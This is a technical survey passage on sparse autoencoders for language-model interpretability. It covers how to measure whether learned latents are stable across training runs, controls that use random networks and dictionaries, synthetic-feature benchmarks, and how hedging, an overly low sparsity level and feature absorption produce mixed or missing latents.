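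A direction can show high agreement between halves of the data and still represent a contrast between two concepts. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) studies the principal directions of word embeddings for a small family tree of organisms. In its theory, one direction separates animals from plants. The next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees, and they have equal eigenvalues, so noise can mix them freely. A split-half test should flag these two as unstable. The direction that separates animals from plants should pass, but it is positive for animals and negative for plants, so labeling it "animal" would be wrong.

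### Principal angles between subspaces

Even when individual directions are unstable, their span may be stable. Let U and V have orthonormal columns that span two r-dimensional subspaces. The singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the r *principal angles* between the subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest that remains among directions perpendicular to those already chosen in the same subspace. The subspaces are identical if all the angles are zero. If the largest angle is 90 degrees, each subspace contains a direction perpendicular to all of the other.

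In the organisms example, two samples may give different mixtures of the bird–fish and flower–tree directions, while the principal angles between the planes those mixtures span stay small. The plane is then reliable, but the individual directions within it are not.

Principal angles contain no information about directions inside a subspace. They also become small by chance when the subspaces are large. Two random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of r/d. In 768 dimensions, that is 0.003 for two planes but 0.52 for two 400-dimensional subspaces. Two subspaces that large must also share at least 32 dimensions. A dictionary with more latents than dimensions usually spans the whole activation space, and if two dictionaries both do, every principal angle between their spans is zero.

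For dictionaries, the test is therefore useful only for small groups of latents. An analyst might compare a cluster of latents from one run with its closest counterparts from another. Choosing counterparts for their similarity makes the angles smaller even between unrelated dictionaries, so the analyst also needs to compare the result with the angles for random directions chosen in the same way.

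### Matching latents between dictionaries

Latents have no natural order, so comparing two dictionaries starts with deciding which latents correspond. The simplest rule is the *best match*, which pairs each latent in the first dictionary with the latent in the second that has the highest cosine similarity to it. Averaging these similarities gives the mean maximum cosine. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that this rule allows many latents to match the same one. Suppose one dictionary has three near-copies of a direction, and the other has that direction and two perpendicular to it. The mean maximum cosine is about 1 from the first dictionary to the second, but about a third in reverse.

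*Hungarian matching* uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents one to one and maximize their total cosine. In the example it gives an average of a third in both directions. For trained dictionaries of equal size, the choice of rule often matters little. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the sets of latents with a match under the two rules had an intersection-over-union of 0.978.

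The criterion for a match matters far more. Paulo and Belrose call a latent *shared* only if it has the same counterpart when they match encoder rows as when they match dictionary directions, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. The encoder determines when a latent fires, so two latents with the same dictionary direction can fire on different inputs. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied two criteria to the same autoencoders, trained on images of handwritten digits from three random seeds. About 48 per cent of latents had a best match above 0.7 among the dictionary directions, but only 1.7 per cent were shared in the strict sense. A percentage of "shared features" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the criterion. Code overlap, which Nelson and colleagues used, compares the active latents directly.

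Some researchers use the absolute cosine, so that opposite directions count as a match. This suits PCA and autoencoders whose coefficients can be negative. For ReLU and TopK latents, the signed cosine is safer because two opposite latents usually fire on different inputs.

Similar directions tend to have similar meanings. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, matched latents from two autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, generated a written explanation for each latent, and had a language model rate the similarity of each pair's explanations from 1 to 10. Sampled pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

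### The pairwise mean correlation coefficient

Song and colleagues propose a single score for the agreement between two dictionaries A and B. With all directions at unit length, it is

MCC(A, B) = (1/n) · max over M of Σ |aᵢ·bⱼ|,

where M is a one-to-one matching, the sum runs over its pairs (i, j), and n is the size of the smaller dictionary. When both dictionaries come from training, this is the *pairwise mean correlation coefficient*, or PW-MCC. A value of 1 means that they are identical apart from order and sign. The dictionary agreement that Nelson and colleagues reported is essentially the same quantity.

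PW-MCC is an average, so very different sets of latents can have the same score. A PW-MCC of 0.8 could mean that four fifths of the latents have identical counterparts and the rest have perpendicular ones, or that every latent is 37 degrees from its counterpart. An analyst could trust most of the dictionary in the first case but should be wary of all of it in the second, so the distribution of cosines should accompany the average.

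The score for random directions also depends on the number of directions and dimensions. For two random dictionaries of 16,384 latents in 512 dimensions, the best match averages about 0.18. The average is much higher in small artificial problems. In one test with 16 known features in 8 dimensions, Song and colleagues compared the learned directions with the true ones by the same formula. A TopK autoencoder scored 0.97, and a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty scored 0.63. But 16 random directions would score roughly 0.6, so the ReLU autoencoder's result may be little better than chance.

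### Same subspace, different directions

Suppose one run learns two perpendicular latents, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another learns the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. Each latent has a cosine of 0.707 with its counterpart. At the usual threshold of 0.7, every latent counts as reproduced, even though each one in the second run is an equal mixture of both latents in the first. If the first run had found the true features, the second would have failed to separate them.

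In three dimensions, let the first run learn the three axes and the second learn

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3.

These vectors are also perpendicular and have unit length, so the second run is again a rotation of the first. The largest cosine between latents from different runs is now 0.667, only 0.04 lower than before. No latent passes the threshold, so the share of reproduced latents drops from 100 per cent to 0. In both examples the two runs span the same subspace, so every principal angle is zero.

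| Second run compared with the first | Mean cosine after matching | Latents above 0.7 | Largest principal angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same latents in another order | 1 | 100% | 0° |
| Two latents rotated by 45° in their plane | 0.707 | 100% | 0° |
| Three latents rotated as above | 0.667 | 0% | 0° |
| One of two latents replaced by one outside the plane | 0.5 | 50% | 90° |

Detecting a failure of separation requires both cosines and principal angles. When cosines are low, small principal angles indicate that the runs have found the same subspace but divided it differently, while a large principal angle indicates that one run has found something the other lacks. Raising the cosine threshold to 0.9 would exclude equal mixtures, but a latent with a cosine of 0.9 can still have a component of 0.44 in some other direction.

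### Reappearance over many seeds

Testing whether a particular latent recurs reliably takes more than two runs, because a single match could be luck. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations and chose one as the anchor. The *reappearance probability* of an anchor latent is the fraction of the other 95 autoencoders that contain a latent whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if this probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

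The standard error of the estimate is at most about 0.05 with 95 comparisons but can reach 0.18 with eight, which is too large to distinguish a latent that recurs in half of all runs from one that recurs in two thirds. The probability also depends on the threshold, so a latent that rotates by up to 45 degrees between runs can still count as perfectly stable.

Comparing runs tests only the effects of what the researchers vary between them. Gerasimov and colleagues fed every autoencoder the same activations in the same order, so their runs differ only in initial values. Runs that share their initial values may agree for that reason alone. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the autoencoders in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so agreement among them is weak evidence.

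A latent with a low reappearance probability may still belong to a subspace that recurs across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 80 features in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane, with 8 features active at a time. Latents for the general features reappeared almost always, while those for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The latents for the plane still spanned subspaces that were more similar across runs than expected by chance. Recovery here was at the level of the subspace, and the cause is known because the plane was built into the data.

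In GPT-2, the main directions of one run's unstable latents captured nearly as much of another run's unstable latents as of their own. However, the unstable latents were spread over roughly 60 per cent of the dimensions of the activation space, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60 per cent. The result is good evidence that unstable latents concentrate in a common region, but it does not identify small groups of latents that rotate among themselves between runs.

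### Random networks and random dictionaries

Researchers often judge latents by whether a language model can explain them. The model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a description, and a second model uses the description to predict where else the latent fires. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a good score requires a trained network. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized versions of each. One version had entirely random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, another kept only the trained word embeddings, and a third was the network before training. As a negative control, they fed the trained network fresh random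 noise in place of every word's embedding.

In many settings, latents from the random networks had explanation scores similar to those of latents from the trained network, while the noise control scored close to chance. The scores of trained and random networks differed more in the smallest models than in the largest.

Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so a latent can fire for a single word and be easy to explain, as one did for the word "small". If the input has the form x = Az with a sparse z, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WA)z, which has the same sparse code with new directions. Heap and colleagues regard sparse structure inherited from the input as one possible explanation for such latents.

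Heap and colleagues did find that latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words in the trained network, while in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few. Their result therefore undermines only the narrower inference that a latent with a good explanation represents a concept the network has learned, and they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. A good explanation does not show that a latent's direction is unique either. Paulo and Belrose found a latent for country abbreviations in US Supreme Court citations whose explanation scored 0.87, but its cosine similarity with its counterpart in another run was only 0.10.

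Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the control with reappearance probabilities. On a randomly initialised GPT-2, explanation scores could still be high, but the share of stable latents fell sharply at a wide range of thresholds. Stability therefore distinguished a trained network from a random one when explanation scores failed to. They tested only one architecture.

A complementary control keeps the trained network but randomizes the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma-2 2B while requiring each dictionary direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. Explanations for these autoencoders scored 0.88, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. But a cosine of 0.8 allows a rotation of up to 37 degrees, so a latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can still reach a cosine of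 0.6 with it.

Freezing the directions completely at random values is a stricter test. Explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures, fell from 0.85 with full training to 0.58 with frozen directions. The score on a test of targeted edits to facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. In one comparison, the accuracy with which a single latent could detect a labelled concept was 0.70, the same as with full training. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will correlate with almost any concept. Comparing dictionaries from different seeds would reveal that the directions were frozen, because two random dictionaries match only at chance level.

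### Agreement on a wrong direction

Two perpendicular features that always fire together at equal strength can lead every run to the same merged latent, halfway between them. Matching cosines, PW-MCC and reappearance probability are then all 1, and the principal angle between the runs is zero. The restricted-isometry score may also miss the merging, because it measures only overlap between latents. More seeds cannot help, and more samples cannot help either when correlation has turned a principal direction towards a mixture of features.

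Only a comparison with the true directions reveals the error, and this requires data with known features. Korznikov and colleagues define the recovery of feature i as the highest cosine between its true direction and any latent:

recovery(aᵢ) = max over j of cos(aᵢ, dⱼ),

where dⱼ is the dictionary direction of latent j. The merged latent has a cosine of 0.707 with both features, so a threshold of 0.7 would count both as recovered. A recovery test therefore needs a stricter threshold, and one-to-one matching to stop a single latent from counting twice.

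Korznikov and colleagues used the score to test whether good reconstruction implies correct directions. They generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 independent features, with 20 active on average, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity level. One of the architectures, BatchTopK, applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of inputs instead of to each one. When all features were equally frequent, it explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine above 0.8. An ordinary TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them. When some features were much rarer than others, all four architectures explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per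 cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

Song and colleagues apply their MCC formula to a learned and a true dictionary to get the *ground-truth MCC*, or GT-MCC. They trained autoencoders with 160 latents on data with 80 features and found a GT-MCC of 0.95 but a PW-MCC of 0.77. The two scores differ because GT-MCC averages over only the 80 latents that best match the features, while PW-MCC averages over all 160. A dictionary can therefore contain nearly every true direction and still be unstable because of its surplus latents. A high GT-MCC also does not imply that every latent represents a feature.

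With 80 latents for 800 features, GT-MCC fell to 0.75 and PW-MCC to 0.60. Song and colleagues conclude that PW-MCC can serve as a practical lower bound on GT-MCC when the true features are unknown. The bound held in their artificial data, but it doesn't hold in general, since the merged latent has a PW-MCC of 1 and a GT-MCC of 0.71.

GT-MCC and recovery scores need the complete list of true directions, which researchers have only for data they generate themselves. Absorption scores need only labels for particular concepts, so they also work on real networks. The other measures need no ground truth and apply to any network, but they can give good results even when every direction is a mixture.

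## Experiments with known features: correlation and the wrong sparsity level

To create data with known features, researchers choose a direction for each feature, how often it is active, and which other features it is active with. They then generate activations by adding the directions of the active features, train an autoencoder on the activations alone, and compare its latents with the known features. To correlate two features, they typically draw two Gaussian numbers with a chosen correlation, one for each feature, and activate a feature when its number exceeds a threshold.

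In these experiments, autoencoders mix correlated features when they have too few latents or allow too few to be active at once. Under either restriction, a dictionary of mixed features reconstructs the activations better than the true directions do, so a better optimiser would not remove the mixing.

### Too few latents

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) begins with two features and a single latent. The features have perpendicular directions a₁ and a₂ in a 50-dimensional space, and each has strength 1 whenever it is active. Ideally, the latent would represent the more frequent feature and ignore the other. In *hedging*, the latent mixes in part of the other feature because this lowers the reconstruction error. The first feature is active on 25 per cent of inputs, and the table shows how the result depends on the second feature.

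| Relation between the features | Second active when first is active | Second active when first is inactive | Direction of the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | a₁ |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | a₁ plus part of a₂ |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | a₁ plus part of a₂, with a weak L1 penalty |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | a₁ minus part of a₂ |

The decoder's offset b helps to explain this pattern. Suppose that the latent fires exactly when the first feature is active, always at strength 1. The best offset is then the average contribution of the second feature while the first is inactive. When the latent fires, it must correct this average, so its best direction is

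a₁ + (q₁ − q₀)a₂,

where q₁ and q₀ are the probabilities in the second and third columns. The coefficient of a₂ is 0 for independent features, 0.2 for hierarchical ones, 0.1 for positively correlated ones and −0.1 for anti-correlated ones, which matches the signs in the table. In the independent case, the trained offset was indeed 0.2a₂.

A stronger L1 penalty prevents hedging only in the positively correlated case. In that case, mixing in a₂ makes the latent fire on inputs that contain only the second feature, which increases the penalty. Chanin and colleagues found hedging with a penalty coefficient of 0.001 but not with 0.1. In the hierarchical case, the second feature never occurs alone. In the anti-correlated case, the mixed-in component is negative and causes no extra firing. The penalty therefore does not discourage mixing in either case.

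With two latents, the autoencoder recovered both features in the positively correlated and anti-correlated cases, even with the weak penalty. Correlation therefore does not prevent recovery in this small example if there are enough latents. In the hierarchical case, adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

### One latent performs uncentred PCA

The hierarchical case is simple enough to solve exactly. Call the first feature the parent and the second the child. The parent is active alone with probability p₁ and together with the child with probability p₂, and otherwise the activation is zero. The autoencoder has one latent with unit direction w, no offsets, and *tied weights*, meaning that w serves as both encoder row and dictionary direction. For directions between a₁ and a₂, w·x is never negative, so the ReLU has no effect and the squared error is

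‖x − (w·x)w‖² = ‖x‖² − (w·x)².

The first term does not depend on w, so minimising the average error means maximising the average of (w·x)², which equals wᵀMw with M = E[xxᵀ]. M is the covariance matrix computed without subtracting the mean. The best w is the leading eigenvector of M, so the autoencoder performs uncentred PCA.

Along a₁ and a₂, the averages of the squares are p₁ + p₂ and p₂, and the average of the product is p₂. With these in place of the variances and the covariance, the earlier rotation formula for two correlated concepts gives the angle θ of the best w from a₁ towards a₂:

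tan 2θ = 2p₂ / p₁.

| Parent alone, p₁ | Parent with child, p₂ | Best angle from the parent | Child component relative to parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 6° | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 13° | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 17° | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 32° | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 40° | 0.85 |

The latent matches the parent only if the child never occurs. As the parent becomes less likely to occur alone, the latent approaches the direction of the sum a₁ + a₂, which is 45 degrees from the parent's. The two eigenvalues of M differ by √(p₁² + 4p₂²), which is always positive, so the best direction is unique even when it differs from the parent's.

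The second row of the table has the same probabilities as the hierarchical experiment above. In that experiment, the trained latent's child component was about a quarter of its parent component, close to the predicted 0.24, even though the autoencoder had offsets and separate encoder and decoder weights. Offsets matter little here because the activation is zero whenever the parent is inactive. They matter much more for independent features. For two with frequencies of 25 and 20 per cent, uncentred PCA would put the latent 32 degrees from the first feature, but the trained autoencoder, which had an offset, learned a₁ correctly.

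Chanin and colleagues also plotted the loss of a tied one-latent autoencoder across a range of mixtures of parent and child. They used p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.1, then swapped the two values. Both curves had a single minimum between a₁ and a₁ + a₂, and the formula places these minima at 17 and 40 degrees. Adding an L1 penalty with coefficient 0.1 to the squared error did not visibly move the minima, since it shifts the best angle by less than 0.2 degrees.

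### Looking for hedging in language models

In language models, Chanin and colleagues looked for an indirect sign of hedging. If a latent includes part of a feature that the dictionary lacks, giving that feature its own latent should remove that part from the old one. They trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B for 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained for another 250 million. They also continued training a copy without the new latents on the same tokens.

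Their *hedging degree* is how much the old latents differ between the two copies along the directions spanned by the new latents, minus the difference along 64 random directions. On Gemma-2 2B, it was much higher for narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but remained above zero even with 65,536 latents. The sparsity level had a smaller effect than dictionary width.

One example suggests that the metric detects the parent–child relation that the theory predicts. When the researchers added one latent to a dictionary of 8,192, the new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use for these and other links.

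The comparison with random directions is weak, however, because trained latents probably lie mostly in directions along which activations vary a lot, and random differences between two training runs may be largest there too. The hedging degree could then be positive without any hedging. A better control would be to measure the change along 64 trained latents from an unrelated dictionary. The decline with dictionary size is stronger evidence, because hedging should decrease as the dictionary grows, but it does not measure how much of each latent is mixed.

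### A sparsity level that is too low

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found similar mixing in dictionaries with one latent for every feature. They varied the sparsity level, which most papers call L0. In their smallest test, five perpendicular features were each active on 40 per cent of inputs, so the true sparsity level was 2. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

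The researchers used BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a whole batch, so the average per input can be a fraction. With a sparsity level of 2, the autoencoder learned all five directions. With 1.8, the four latents for the other features each mixed in a positive amount of the first feature, or a negative amount when the correlation was −0.4. The researchers started the run at 1.8 from the true directions, so training moved the latents away from them.

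To see why, suppose that two perpendicular features i and j are both active but only latent i is allowed to fire, so feature j is missing from the reconstruction. Turning latent i towards j by a small ε recovers some of the missing part and reduces the squared error by about 2εmᵢmⱼ, where mᵢ and mⱼ are the features' strengths. On inputs where feature j is absent, or where its own latent also fires, the turn increases the error only in proportion to ε². A small enough turn therefore lowers the average error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to prove that the true directions are not even a local minimum when the sparsity level is too low.

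Their numerical example is again the parent–child case. The parent occurs alone with probability 0.4 and with the child with probability 0.4, and only one latent may fire at a time. If the latents match the two features, the average squared error is 0.4. Turning the parent's latent 34 degrees towards the child reduces the error to 0.154, almost the minimum for a single latent. With two latents, the error can fall to zero if one points along a₁ and the other along a₁ + a₂. The second latent then represents both features together, and no latent represents the child.

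The proof assumes an autoencoder without offsets, for which turning latent i towards j always helps if the two features ever occur together as described. It therefore predicts positive mixing even for independent or anti-correlated features. In the experiments, however, mixing disappeared at zero correlation and became negative when the correlation was negative. This is probably because the trained autoencoders had offsets. As in the one-latent experiments, an offset can supply the average contribution of a feature that is left out, so that only correlation causes the latents to mix.

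### Reconstruction favours the wrong dictionary

A larger test used 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with randomly chosen correlations and 11 features active on average. At a sparsity level of 11, the autoencoder learned every feature, although the features were correlated and far less sparse than the guarantee by Cui and colleagues requires. At a level of 5, every latent mixed several features. At 18, some latents did, but many were correct.

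Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an autoencoder from the true directions and allowed it only five active latents on average. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained autoencoder with mixed latents. The true dictionary gave the worse reconstruction at every level they tested below 11 active latents. Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity, and on such a plot the correct dictionary would look worse than an incorrect one.

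Correcting the sparsity level during training does not always work. The autoencoder still learned the true features when the researchers gradually lowered the level from 20 to 11, but many latents remained wrong when they raised it from 2 to 11, apparently because training had reached a poor local minimum. Starting with too many active latents is therefore safer than starting with too few.

### Finding the right sparsity level

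If several latents mix in the same feature, their directions overlap more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose computing the average absolute cosine between all pairs of dictionary directions,

c_dec = average of |dᵢ·dⱼ| over all pairs i ≠ j,

for autoencoders with different sparsity levels, and looking for the minimum. In the 50-feature test, the minimum was at the true level of 11. It was still roughly there when they squeezed the 50 features into 40 dimensions, so that the directions had to overlap.

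They also tried a dictionary of only 25 latents. On average, 7.6 of the 25 most frequent features are active, and c_dec was lowest when the sparsity level was near that number. The latents were also cleanest there, but they still contained parts of the features that had no latent. A suitable sparsity level therefore depends on dictionary size, and choosing it well cannot make up for missing latents.

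The researchers trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on two language models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B. The curve had a clear minimum on Llama but was nearly flat over a wide range on layer 5 of Gemma. In both models, c_dec rose sharply once the sparsity level fell below about 200. Sparse probes, which are classifiers that detect a labelled concept from a few latents, were also most accurate around that level. For layer 12 of Gemma, the researchers estimate that the correct level is 200 to 250 active latents, whereas most publicly available autoencoders they surveyed have fewer than 100.

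They recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out levels that are clearly too low. It also detects mixing only when latents share a component. If each latent mixes in a different missing feature, all the directions can remain perpendicular and c_dec stays at zero. The measure gives better scores to dictionaries with little overlap, although related concepts in a real network may well have overlapping directions.

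The probing results give some independent support, but they are imprecise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested a closely related set of 113 probing tasks on four similar autoencoders, each trained from three seeds. With probes that used 16 latents, as in the search for the right sparsity level, a different autoencoder scored best for each seed. Probing can therefore support the claim that 10 active latents are too few for Gemma, but it can hardly support a choice between 200 and 250.

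### Larger synthetic benchmarks

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a much larger test that combines correlation, hierarchy and superposition. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average and some far more frequent than others. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a child can be active only if its parent is, and no two siblings can be active together. They recommend using 4,096 latents, arguing that dictionaries for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features.

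They measured how well each latent detects its closest feature. *Precision* is the share of a latent's firings on which the feature is present, *recall* is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean. The Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on their own, had the highest average F1, about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels for the 4,096 most frequent features reached 0.974, so the activations contain enough information to detect these features more accurately. Raising the sparsity level increased recall but lowered precision.

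Stronger correlations improved reconstruction for most architectures but slightly lowered F1, as expected from hedging. The effect was small, probably because superposition and hierarchy already caused most of the errors. The effect of correlation on the match between learned and true directions was unclear.

The benchmark also included a matching pursuit autoencoder, which has a more powerful encoder that selects latents one at a time. It had the best reconstruction of the five architectures, but its directions matched the features poorly. Reducing the number of dimensions made the features overlap more, which improved its reconstruction further but made its directions and F1 worse. The encoder was evidently using chance overlaps between features to fit the activations.

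| Experiment | Features | Dimensions | Latents | Active features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 50-feature test | 50 | 100 | 50 | 11 | BatchTopK recovers every feature |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equally frequent features | 3,200 | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | BatchTopK recovers 0.1%, TopK 99.9% |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 768 | 4,096 | 34 | Best F1 about 0.88 |

In the first two experiments, the number of latents and the sparsity level were both correct, yet BatchTopK recovered every feature in one and almost none in the other. The correct sparsity level therefore does not guarantee recovery when features overlap heavily. TopK did better than BatchTopK in the second row, which casts doubt on the assumption in *Sparse but Wrong* that its BatchTopK results would also apply to TopK. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its fixed limit on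 active latents for every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

Researchers can also use known features to test the scores they apply to language models. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench and checked whether standard scores rose with the true quality of the latents. One score measures how well removing a few latents corrects a classifier that relies on a misleading cue, such as gender in place of profession. When the test removed many latents, this score was higher for worse autoencoders. On Gemma-2 2B, the same version of the score fell as training progressed. That drop would be hard to interpret on its own, but the results on artificial data give a reason to distrust it.

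### From artificial data to real networks

Artificial data are best suited to establishing causes because researchers can change one correlation, or allow a few more active latents, while keeping everything else constant. Nonlinear features also can't explain a failure on such data, because the features are linear by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that autoencoders that fail in this setting are unlikely to work on real language models.

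That conclusion assumes that the artificial data are no harder than real activations in other respects, such as how much feature directions overlap. In SynthSAEBench's data, a feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature is about 0.15 on average. SynthSAEBench compares this to the overlap among a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2 2B. Even ten trillion random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would reach only about 0.16. In the 100-dimensional data of Korznikov and colleagues, the average is about 0.36. BatchTopK may therefore have failed on those data because their features overlap far more than a real model's, unless real features cluster in similar directions.

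Success on artificial data does not guarantee success on real networks. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, and some may not be linear. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that their benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in language models, such as the gap between autoencoders and supervised classifiers. This makes the benchmark's assumptions more plausible, but other causes could produce the same patterns.

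With artificial data, researchers also define the correct features in advance. In a language model, a latent that combines "this text is in French" with "this text mentions France" is a mixture only if the network represents these as two features. To establish that, researchers would need evidence that the network uses the two concepts separately.

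## Hierarchical and multi-dimensional concepts: absorption and splitting

Some concepts are inherently related, so collecting different texts cannot separate them. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, and the days of the week form a cycle, which is represented in a plane rather than along a line. Sparse autoencoders handle both cases badly, even with enough latents and a suitable sparsity level. In *absorption*, a specific latent takes over a general feature's direction, and the general latent fails to fire where it should. In *splitting*, several latents share one feature.

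### Why one latent is cheaper than two

Let a₁ be the direction of "starts with S" and a₂ the direction of "this word is *short*", both of unit length and perpendicular. Most words that start with S contribute a₁ to the activation, while "short" contributes a₁ + a₂. With one latent per feature, "short" activates both latents at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. Two changes reduce this cost:

1. The second latent's direction turns to (a₁ + a₂)/√2, so this latent can reconstruct "short" alone, with a coefficient of 1.41.
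2. The first latent's encoder row changes from a₁ to a₁ − a₂. It still gives 1 for other words that start with S, but for "short" it gives (a₁ − a₂)·(a₁ + a₂) = 0.

The reconstruction is still exact for every word. "Short" now needs one active latent instead of two, and its penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. But the latent for "starts with S" no longer activates on "short".

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that a sparsity penalty favours this change at every stage. They let the encoder rows be a₁ − δa₂ and a₂, and the dictionary directions a₁ and a₂ + δa₁, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). If the general feature occurs alone with probability p₁ and with the specific one with probability p₂, the average L1 penalty is

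p₁ + (2 − δ)p₂,

which falls steadily as δ grows. Their proof lets the second direction become longer than 1. With unit-length directions the penalty is p₁ + (1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))p₂, which also falls all the way to δ = 1.

Absorption can give the same result in every run. The activations in this example lie on only two lines, along a₁ and a₁ + a₂, so a dictionary of two directions with one active latent per input must consist of exactly these. Comparing dictionary directions would not reveal the gap, because the general latent still has the correct direction a₁ and only its encoder row is off, by 45 degrees.

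Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. An autoencoder with four latents recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When a specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the latent for the specific feature learned the sum of the two directions, and the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. A BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty, produced the same pattern in a similar test.

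The gap can be partial. A single absorbing latent cannot adjust the strengths of two features separately, so if the general feature's strength varies, the general latent may fire weakly to make up the difference. In one test, the general latent fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and did not fire when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75. In another test, where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

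### Measuring absorption in a language model

Spelling is a convenient test because every word has a known correct answer. Chanin and colleagues showed Gemma-2 2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier, or *probe*, on the activations at that word and compared it with the most similar latent in the public Gemma Scope autoencoders, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. No autoencoder's latents classified first letters as well as the probes did. When an autoencoder had few active latents, its letter latents made few false detections but missed many words. The reverse was true when it had many active latents.

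In one autoencoder for layer 3, latent 6510 fires on most words starting with S but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for words starting with S, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off latent 1085 greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter, while switching off only the part perpendicular to the probe had no significant effect. The model's answer therefore depended on the absorbed component, which is the part of latent 1085 along the probe direction.

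The absorption score generalises this case:

1. Find the latents that together detect the letter, adding one at a time as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. A letter split over two latents then does not count as absorbed.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all these latents are silent.
3. For each such word, estimate how much removing each active latent would lower the model's output for the correct letter, relative to the average for the other letters.
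4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. It rose as the number of latents increased and as fewer of them could be active at once. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including ReLU and TopK autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B. They regard the rate as an underestimate because it omits cases where general latents fire weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, where attention has already copied the spelling information to another position.

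### Matryoshka autoencoders and other remedies

Matryoshka autoencoders require part of the dictionary to work without the specific latents. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order, choose a series of increasing sizes m, and minimise the sum of the errors

‖x − x̂₍ₘ₎‖²,

where x̂₍ₘ₎ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only. Suppose that the latent for "starts with S" is among the first m and the one for "short" is not. If the general latent stays silent on "short", the squared error at that size is 2, and if it fires, the error is 1. Absorption therefore now makes the reconstruction worse.

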